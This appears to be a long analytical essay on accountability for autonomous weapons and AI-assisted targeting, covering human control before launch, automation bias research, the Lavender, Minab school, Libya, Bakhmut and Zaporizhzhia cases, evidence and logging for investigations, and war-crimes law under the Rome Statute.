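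Limiting the number of attacks gives people a chance to discover a mistake before the weapon repeats it. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, so the limit has to apply to how many drones the commander launches together. If she sends twenty, all twenty may hit local minibuses they have misidentified as trucks before anyone sees the first wreck. Sending four and checking the results before launching more would expose the error sooner, but it would also warn the enemy, whose remaining trucks would probably scatter. If jamming prevents the drones from sending back pictures, another aircraft or people on the ground have to check the results, and the next wave has to wait until they do.

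Banning the weapon from changing its own mission keeps the attack within the commander's order. Without the ban, a drone that found no trucks might extend its search to the next village or accept any large vehicle as a target. The commander could then say truthfully that she had ordered neither. But a drone under this ban will not attack a rocket launcher 200 metres outside its boundary, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can redirect it. This limitation will matter most against mobile targets.

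The requirement that operators be able to deactivate the weapon is the hardest to reconcile with jamming. If a drone attacks unless it receives a signal to stop, jamming would leave operators unable to stop it. Engineers could instead make it attack only while it keeps receiving permission, but then jamming would prevent the attack. Armies want autonomy largely because enemies cut communication links. CSIS credits autonomous navigation with a jump in strike success in Ukraine, which gives some idea of how much less effective drones might be under a rule against flying without a link.

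A workable compromise is for the commander to plan as if the link will fail. She could let the drone search ten square kilometres while an officer watches the video, but program it so that, if the signal disappears, it can attack only inside a fenced depot for the next five minutes and must then neutralise itself. She could then justify every attack the drone was able to make without supervision, and the enemy could not remove her control just by jamming the signal. The minibus commander's boundary and time limit might have been enough for a supervised drone, but hers was unsupervised from the start.

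### Approving what a machine proposes

If the link works, an officer could approve each target before the drone attacks. Sharkey rejects this arrangement, level 3 on his scale, because he expects people to accept whatever the machine proposes.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how readily people defer to advice in a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst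 and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their prior experience, knowledge and familiarity with AI. In the statistical model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident. With AI advice, respondents who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. People trusted a well-tested human analyst more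 than a well-tested AI, but preferred a half-trained AI to a half-trained analyst.

The 23% rate understates how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed with them, because it includes cases where the adviser agreed and they had no reason to switch. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common, the adviser would have disagreed with about half of the first answers, so people may have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. Not every switch was a mistake, though. Respondents averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone with that score might sensibly take advice from a well-tested system. The rate includes switches to both right and wrong advice, so it measures deference in general, not just the excessive deference that counts as automation bias.

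The experiment may still understate the problem for weapons. Respondents had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer approving a strike normally sees the words "military truck" beside the image from the start. An army could likewise make officers classify the vehicle before the software's label appears, which would take a few seconds and leave a record of their own judgment. The results also give some reason to hope that training helps, but the researchers didn't assign people to learn about AI, the respondents were members of the public, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone.

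### Lavender

Two recent wars provide evidence, beyond survey data, about how much human approval is worth. Both cases involve decision-support systems, so they provide no direct evidence about how well autonomous weapons work.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza (summarised in Fortune, 2024). According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine chose someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described the officers as a "rubber stamp". They spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Some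 of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection to a militant group.

At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 people in an hour. If 10% of the names were wrong and the check caught none of them, 18 of the 180 approvals would be errors. The officer checked whether the target was male, which could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake but not a man with a loose connection to a militant. Even a very attentive officer would have missed such a man, so automation bias isn't needed to explain the error.

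The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one.

These accounts conflict more on what the software did than on what the officers did, because the army described its rules and the sources described practice. An officer can work under a directive that requires an independent examination and still spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot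 fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Time-stamped records of what each officer opened before approving a target would probably show whether the examinations took 20 seconds.

If the report is accurate, whoever gave the general approval to use the lists made the most important decision. That person knew the error rate, had more than 20 seconds to decide, and could have required a better check. An inquiry limited to the officers at the screens would miss that person.

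### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had reduced processes from hours or days to seconds. In Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, Manson (2026) cites people familiar with the operations who said the AI tools included Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude running on it. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that the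 tools do not make targeting decisions.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared targets before the war began.

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) cites a Bloomberg figure of 123 children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials who described the internal inquiry to Bloomberg.

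The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the military site in 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not.

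Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It later added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself.

It is well established that American forces used AI tools on a large scale to prepare targets and that an American missile hit the school. The officials' claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven is plausible but rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry. Nobody has shown that AI put the school on the list, and an old database entry would be enough to explain its inclusion.

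Better-rested or more sceptical officers might not have saved the school either, if the screen showed only a military compound. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". The case resembles the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. A person approved the strike, but apparently nobody deciding on it knew what the building was. The analyst who knew that the site had changed had no part in the decision, and those who took part thought that Maven would catch such errors, which Palantir says was not its responsibility.

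### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the drone in the minibus case had a link, and one officer supervised twelve such drones, with three seconds to veto each attack. After the strike, her name would appear beside the minibus in the log.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame and so protects a system they had little control over. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after a sensor failure and the surprised pilots had to take over.

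This is unfair to the officer. It also damages accountability, because investigators who already have someone to blame have less reason to ask who gave her twelve drones and three seconds. Blame for the Patriot shootdowns could easily have stopped with the crew that fired on the Tornado if investigators had not also examined the classification criteria, the training and the missing equipment. Blaming the officer may also fail in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a conviction without them would be hard to obtain as well as unjust.

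However, an officer shouldn't be able to use the idea to excuse everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Their example is a pilot with an automatic collision-avoidance system, who can't inspect it in the last seconds before a crash but can find out before take-off how it works and when to override it. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility moves to them if they did their jobs badly. Similarly, the officer with twelve drones probably couldn't have judged the minibus in three seconds, but she could have told her superiors that nobody can judge anything that quickly. Her superiors are mostly to blame if she did tell them and they ordered her to continue, but she shares the blame if she never mentioned it in six months of such shifts.

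The designers have a matching duty to make this kind of check possible. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues for "co-active design", in which people and machines work as a team. His reason is that weapons that act too fast for effective supervision may make it impossible to prove anyone's intent. Under such a design, the officer could supervise fewer drones and see a picture of the vehicle with the software's main alternatives ("truck 0.83, minibus 0.79"), and the attack could be set not to go ahead if she fails to respond.

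### When control before launch is enough

Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, and others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens for the attack to be under meaningful human control. On that view, the drone in the minibus case could never be under such control, whatever its commander knew.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute the opposing argument to Mark Roorda, who holds that control before launch can suffice. Armies already plan attacks through set procedures, such as NATO's, in which they choose a target, pick a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. If commanders follow these procedures properly, they will launch autonomous weapons only where they can expect the weapons to act as intended. If a commander launches one somewhere else, she is culpable for that decision, and an inquiry can trace the harm to her. On this view, there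 is no gap in accountability because somebody is in control in both cases.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people don't have to exercise control near the target or at the last moment. Decisions in war often take effect after a delay, as with artillery. Asaro's requirement also puts too much weight on the final approval, given that people decided on the targets in the Minab strike and the officers using Lavender reportedly had 20 seconds for each target.

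But Roorda's argument leaves out a commander who follows the procedure and still launches in the wrong place because she overestimates the weapon. She hasn't made a conscious and culpable decision, and the weapon doesn't act as she intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current procedures prevent this. They quote a list by Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy compared with other weapons, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission may need, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A commander who is also running a battle may be unable to consider all of this, even if an official procedure requires it.

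Control before launch seems sufficient when a commander can predict what the weapon will do almost as reliably as if she were making the decisions on the spot. This requires a well-tested weapon, a small and recently observed area, a short period of operation, and a commander who has learned how the weapon fails. An attack on a fenced tank park can meet those conditions without a communications link to the weapon. A search for trucks along a public road usually can't, even with better paperwork, because the traffic is too hard to predict.

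If the commander in the minibus case knew the error rate, she is responsible for the attack and can be asked to defend it. That would be much harder if she launched into ordinary traffic than if she had the road watched until just before launch and saw almost no civilian traffic. If the testers had warned about minibuses but the warning never reached her, she misunderstood the weapon she was launching, and most of the questions should go to whoever left the warning out.

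## Recording an attack and investigating it

After the strike in the minibus case, investigators must be able to find out whether the commander received the testers' warning. Suppose they have only a burnt minibus and some drone parts. The software may have mistaken the minibus for a truck, in which case they would look to the developer and the testers. The operator may have entered a profile that covered any large vehicle, which would make the setting the operator's mistake. Or the drone may have dived at a real truck and missed, which would lead them to whoever decided how close to civilian traffic it could attack. The wreck could look the same in all three cases, so everyone in the chain could point out that it is consistent with someone else's mistake.

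### What an investigator needs

| Evidence | What it would help to settle | Could it survive in the drone? | Who else could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and limits | Whether the area, time and class of target matched what officials had approved | Only the settings, if the storage survives | Headquarters and the unit that programmed the drone |
| Software version | Whether testers and lawyers had examined this version | Yes, if the storage survives | Developer and the unit's maintenance records |
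| Target profile and threshold | Whether people had set the drone to attack such a vehicle | Yes, if the storage survives | Developer and the unit |
| Sensor frames | What the camera recorded before the dive | Only if the software saved them | Nobody, without a radio link |
| Scores | How narrowly the minibus passed the threshold, and what the alternatives were | Only if the software saved them | Nobody, without a radio link |
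| Time of the last human input | Who could still have changed or stopped the attack | Yes, if the software logged it | The unit |
| Earlier test results | What the developer and the officials knew about minibuses | No | Testers, legal reviewer and approving official |

Evidence stored on a drone that destroys itself on impact is hard to preserve and recover. The drone's working memory loses its contents when the power fails. Flash storage keeps data without power and can survive a crash, but the warhead may destroy it, and the remains usually fall in enemy-held territory. Airliner recorders survive crashes because they sit in heavy armoured cases, which a small drone could hardly carry.

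An infrared camera with 640 × 512 pixels, one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 17.7 gigabytes of uncompressed video in half an hour, which fits on a cheap memory card. The difficulty is getting the last few frames off the drone. A drone with a transmitter could send one small image and its scores in a message of a few kilobytes just before impact, though jamming might block it. A second drone filming from a distance would show which vehicle was hit but not how the software scored it.

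The army can store almost everything else in the table before launch, on the ground and at very little cost. Missing sensor frames may be bad luck, but if the order, the settings and the test report are missing too, somebody failed to keep them or got rid of them, and an inquiry can ask who was responsible.

The army under investigation usually holds these records, so it could alter them. One safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from a file, and editing the file changes the code. Before each launch, the unit could send an outside inspector the hashes of the order, the settings and the software. The inspector would learn nothing about the mission but could later check whether the files the unit handed over were the ones it had at launch, though not whether their contents were true.

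### A log and an explanation

A log of the minibus strike might record that at 14:07 a vehicle inside the boundaries scored 0.83 as a truck and 0.79 as a minibus, that the threshold was 0.80, and that the drone dived. These entries show what the system did, but not why the minibus scored 0.83 as a truck.

To find out, investigators could run the same software on the saved frame and change one thing at a time. If the score dropped when they masked the roof rack, the rack had probably raised the original score. They could then check whether the developer's training images included any minibuses with roof racks. They would need both the frame and the exact version of the software, because a later version might give the same minibus a score of 0.61, which would make the strike look inexplicable.

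People can often be held to account without a full explanation of the network's score. An inquiry does not need to know how the network arrived at 0.83 to question an official who dropped the testers' warning. Even a complete explanation of the score would not show why the commander chose a public road. That requires a separate record, made at the time, of what she knew and which alternatives she rejected.

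In *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?* ("Who answers when an autonomous drone makes a mistake?"), Aviv Bar Zohar says an investigation should be able to establish what the last meaningful human decision was, what the weapon had permission to do, what it actually did, and whether its actions complied with the mission, the rules of engagement and the law. He expects investigators to get usable evidence, though he doesn't expect operators to read every line of code. In three recent cases, the public evidence establishes only some of these points.

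### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The Panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Newspapers took this to be the first time robots had hunted people on their own.

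The Panel's strongest finding is that the weapon reached Libya. The Panel lists the Kargu-2 under Turkey's violations of the arms embargo and dates the identification to 27 May 2020. Investigating such transfers was central to its work, and images of a weapon can be good evidence that someone delivered it.

The Panel's wording is much looser about how the Kargu-2 was used. It wrote that the piloted drones "or" the autonomous weapons had attacked the convoys, so the sentence doesn't attribute any particular strike to a Kargu-2. A weapon that doesn't require a link may also still have had one. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces an article from The Verge that makes this point. The article also applies the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's retreating troops, but the Panel was referring to his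 Pantsir air-defence systems. The Panel's paragraph doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2.

Two experts quoted in the article disagreed about what to infer. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer. The manufacturer's brochure advertises machine learning that can deal with vehicles and people, but it isn't evidence of how a unit in Libya set the weapon.

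Kallenborn himself explained why the question may stay open. Autonomy depends on programming, so a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not a person is flying it. Investigators could not tell from the wreckage alone whether a person was in control. They would need the drone's stored settings, the control station's log, or a recording of radio traffic at the moment of the attack.

### Near Bakhmut, about 2024

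Drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers on their own in a test. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he had supplied the technology and was speaking at a press conference organised by a Ukrainian embassy. He said the test took place about two years earlier.

Kokhanovskyy describes the test in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link and sent back no video. Piloted drones later checked the area and found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody had recorded the attack. Kokhanovskyy had not overseen the test, and said that a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had carried it out during a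 Ukrainian counteroffensive.

One man claims that the test took place, and the people who ran it inferred that the drones had killed the soldiers. At an active front, artillery, mines or a piloted drone could have killed them instead. Pictures of the same ground taken shortly before the test, or drone fragments beside the bodies, would help to rule this out. If each drone could attack only once, the three reported targets leave several of the ten drones unaccounted for. Those drones may have crashed, found no target, hit the same truck as another drone, or hit something that nobody went to look at.

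RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* reports that the inspection drones recorded the bodies and the destroyed equipment, so some footage may exist. It also reports that Kokhanovskyy's current company, Aero Center, had no connection with the test. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody had published video of the attack or other direct evidence of what the drones did.

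He sells drones, so he would gain from a story about how well the technology works. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. He would gain from that too. But he was also describing something that the current rules forbid, which people don't usually invent about their own side. A Ukrainian drone officer, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, told New Scientist that his unit keeps an operator involved. He had no part in the test, so this is no evidence against it.

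Some such test seems quite likely to have happened, but what it hit is much less certain. Ars Technica prefaced the story with "if true", according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. Others omit that caveat, including *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which treats the deaths of "at least two combatants" as fact.

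Kokhanovskyy's account, even if accurate, leaves out the most important legal facts. He told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The target profile was therefore apparently very broad, and no one watched to see whether a soldier was wounded, surrendering, or on the Ukrainian side. The unit's orders and its reconnaissance records from before the launch could show who judged the area safe to attack.

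### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The deaths are well established. The evidence that no person was flying the drone comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, whom the New York Times interviewed for an August investigation.

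Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, and because the module was not encrypted, they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for the kinds of target it was trained to recognise. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the targets reportedly included propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins.

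A missing antenna and radio silence are good evidence that a drone had no pilot, as long as investigators have also ruled out a fibre-optic cable, which lets someone fly a drone without radio. They don't show that the drone could choose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. An Nvidia computer could be there only to match the ground against stored images. The best evidence that the drone could choose its own target is the code for recognising objects, which has not been published for outsiders to check.

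There is also some doubt about which drone each piece came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider refers to the wreckage of other Russian drones. Reporters photographed modules in two drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Similar drones in the same raid probably carried the same software, but a court would still want to see the parts from the fatal drone and a record of everyone who handled them.

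The accounts agree that the drone never reached its target. Operators had sent it towards the station, where the software was supposed to pick the final aim point. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If so, no software mistook these three people for a target. The drone may not have selected a propane tank by then, and investigators could find out only from its camera frames or logs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. She may be right about the kind of drone, but the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been its failure to avoid the building.

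The case might not meet the definition in the GGE's 2026 report, because people had picked the station and Russia could argue that the tanks at one station are a specific group of targets rather than a class. That argument would be weaker if the code showed that the drone could also search for tanks elsewhere. Deciding whether the case meets the definition would not settle who is accountable. Somebody chose a petrol station in a city, beside an apartment building, and an inquiry should ask that person what military purpose the station served and what the drone's tests had shown about flying between buildings.

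Investigators in Zaporizhzhia read a good deal from storage that had survived. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore goes too far in arguing that once jamming cuts a drone off, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. But the investigators reportedly read data that people had loaded before launch. Russia holds the information about why the station was chosen.

### The duty to investigate

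The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, which include wilfully killing civilians, and to try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to report breaches by people under their control and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The ICRC's study of customary law describes a wider duty on states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces or nationals, or on their territory. Both Russia and Ukraine would therefore have to investigate a suspected war crime in Zaporizhzhia.

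The duty to investigate begins with a suspicion of a crime, which an attack by an autonomous weapon may not raise. If a pilot fires at a minibus, people will obviously ask why. If a drone does so, the army can record a malfunction and close the file without considering whether there was a crime, which also depends on what somebody knew or intended. Better evidence might have raised a suspicion, but without one nobody has to collect that evidence. States could avoid this problem by examining every strike by an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian, whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

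The attacker's own military usually investigates first. It has the orders, the software and the witnesses, but also the strongest reason to find that nothing went wrong. It may also keep the results secret, as the Pentagon was still doing nine months after the Minab school strike. Some secrecy is justified, because the enemy could use a published target profile to disguise its trucks. That is a reason to let cleared investigators from outside the chain of command read the file, and to publish the findings without the profile.

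The country that was attacked has the wreckage and the victims but can't summon the attacker's commander. The International Criminal Court has been investigating crimes in Ukraine since 2022, and its jurisdiction there covers Russian suspects, but it has no police and Russia doesn't cooperate with it. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing acceptance in 2019. Few investigations of autonomous weapons will have the advantages of the RAF's inquiry into the Tornado, which concerned an intact Patriot battery, its surviving crew and an ally.

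Proprietary software also makes investigation harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the companies building these systems fiercely protect their commercial secrets. If an army has bought only the finished program, without the training images or the developer's test results, even an honest military investigator can't find out why the program gave a minibus a score of 0.83. Courts already let experts examine trade secrets under confidentiality orders. For weapons, the simplest remedy is a purchase contract that requires the developer to keep each version and its test data, and to give investigators access to them after a strike.

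### Making records mandatory

Bar Zohar's LEGIT, which he presents as a research proposal and not an established standard, would make states plan for the investigation while they are still designing the weapon. Its five elements are legal review, explainability and evidence, governance, human involvement, and training and assessment of the technology. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece in Help Net Security, calls for international rules on incident reporting, forensic capability and the authority to investigate. LEGIT would help to produce the evidence, and the international rules would give somebody outside the army the power to request it. If a state adopted only record-keeping, it could have excellent records that no outsider has the right to see.

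It would be better to require a basic record before every launch than to require every drone to bring back its sensor frames. A sensor-frame rule would be hard to enforce and would probably fail, because armies would argue, with some justification, that expendable drones can't comply. The basic record should be required without exception and include the order, the limits, the software version, the profile and threshold, the test results the commander received, and who approved the attack and when. Recording in flight could be compulsory for weapons that have a link or return to base. For other weapons, the legal reviewer should have to explain in writing why the developer could not build in a recorder or a final transmission.

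Investigators could read the Russian modules because nobody had encrypted them, and no army is likely to leave its logs unencrypted on purpose. An encrypted log is useless to the victims' side unless someone besides the attacking force holds a key. As a compromise, a state might deposit its keys with its own military prosecutor or parliamentary inspector. It probably wouldn't give them to an international body during a war.

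The rule also needs a consequence for missing records, or a commander who keeps none would be safer than one who keeps honest ones. A criminal court can't convict a commander of a war crime just because records are missing. But an army can discipline whoever launched the weapon without making the record, and suspend the weapon's use until the unit complies. An inquiry into the state's conduct could also draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records.

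## Deciding whether a soldier or commander has committed a crime

An army can question the commander in the minibus case, discipline her or end her career without proving that she committed a crime. To convict her, a criminal court must find that she did something the law forbids, with the state of mind that the crime requires (mens rea). The main definitions of war crimes are in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). National courts also try war crimes, sometimes under wider definitions. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the international lawyer Marta Bo reports that no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or any other AI targeting system. Lawyers must therefore rely on rules that courts have applied only to other weapons.

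### Two crimes that might fit

Article 8 of the International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. The court's *Article 8 (2) (e)* lists three main elements for internal wars: the accused directed an attack, civilians were the object of the attack, and the accused intended them to be its object. The elements for wars between states match these. The crime does not require anyone to die. According to Case Matrix Network, an online collection of case law, ICC judges have held that it is complete when the attack is launched. A parallel crime in Additional Protocol I does require death or serious injury.

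The other possible crime is launching a disproportionate attack. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) requires proof that the accused launched an attack that would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage she anticipated, and that she knew this. The ordinary rule of proportionality forbids excessive harm, so the word "clearly" leaves some unlawful attacks outside the crime. A footnote adds that the accused must have made the value judgement herself, and that the court must assess it on the information she had at the time. A commander who honestly believed that destroying one truck justified killing thirty passengers could therefore argue that she had not committed this crime, though the argument would probably be weak.

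The Rome Statute contains no crime of disproportionate attack for internal wars. So an ICC prosecutor could not have charged anyone with that crime for fighting in Libya's civil war in 2020, regardless of what the Kargu-2 drone did there.

Which crime fits the strike on the minibus depends partly on what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole 30-minute search for trucks, the passengers are incidental casualties, and the court would ask about proportionality. If it is the drone's final dive, the object of the attack was a minibus full of civilians, but the commander did not intend to attack it because she was trying to hit trucks. No court has had to choose between these readings for an autonomous weapon.

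Some of the most likely failures are not separate crimes. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither the Rome Statute nor the protocol makes it a crime to neglect precautions, such as verifying a target. Neither has a general crime of indiscriminate attack, meaning one that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. The Yugoslavia tribunal and later the ICC addressed this by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this awkward because someone who attacks indiscriminately has usually risked civilians' lives without aiming at them.

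### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Criminal lawyers distinguish intent in this sense from two lesser states of mind.

| State of mind | The commander at launch | Enough under article 30? |
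|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants civilians to die and uses the drone to kill them | Yes |
| Knowledge | Wants only trucks destroyed but is practically certain that civilians will die too | Yes, for the deaths |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious, unjustified risk to civilians and launches anyway | Probably not |
| Negligence | Doesn't think of the risk, though a careful commander would have | No |

Many European legal systems have a concept close to recklessness called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, ICC judges read "will occur" as excluding this and requiring something close to certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats the exclusion as a fixed obstacle to prosecuting users of autonomous weapons. Bo reports that scholars still disagree about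 *dolus eventualis*. The narrow reading is stronger, since article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. The judges also required proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

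*Galić* may reach further than the Rome Statute for two reasons. The protocol uses "wilfully" where the statute uses "intentionally", and article 30 of the statute lists intent and knowledge but not recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal's own statute also lacked the Rome Statute's detailed general provisions, according to a report from American University, so its judges had more freedom. The tribunal has closed, but a national court that applies the protocol could still follow *Galić*, and might convict a commander whom a court applying the Rome Statute would acquit.

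Prosecutors rarely have a confession, and ICC judges may infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances. A signed briefing on the drone's error rate would be strong evidence of what the commander knew. A mistake about the facts excuses her if it means she lacked the required state of mind. The statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless belief that the road was empty could lead to an acquittal.

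### The commander's own act and the acts of subordinates

A commander who orders the launch is responsible for her own actions. Under article 25, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly or through another person, even an innocent one, and can also be guilty of ordering it. If she told the operator that the drone was flying to a closed enemy base when she knew it was flying to a busy road, she could be guilty although he was not. The prosecutor could treat the drone as a weapon, like a rifle, and wouldn't need to treat it as a person.

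According to Bo, the lawyer Paola Gaeta considers it unclear whether a prohibited attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act. The doubt is weakest when the commander expected this kind of error and strongest when nobody could have predicted what the software did.

Article 28, on command responsibility, punishes a superior for failing to control other people. The table compares an ordinary case, in which soldiers murder villagers, with one in which the drone makes an error and no human below the commander commits a crime.

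| What the prosecutor must prove against a military commander | Soldiers murder villagers | The drone destroys the minibus |
|---|---|---|
| She had effective command or authority, and control, over the forces | She commands the unit | She could set the drone up and withhold it, but not recall it |
| Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction | Murder | None, because the drone has no state of mind |
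| She knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crime | She had reports of earlier killings | She may have known of a fault, which is not a crime |
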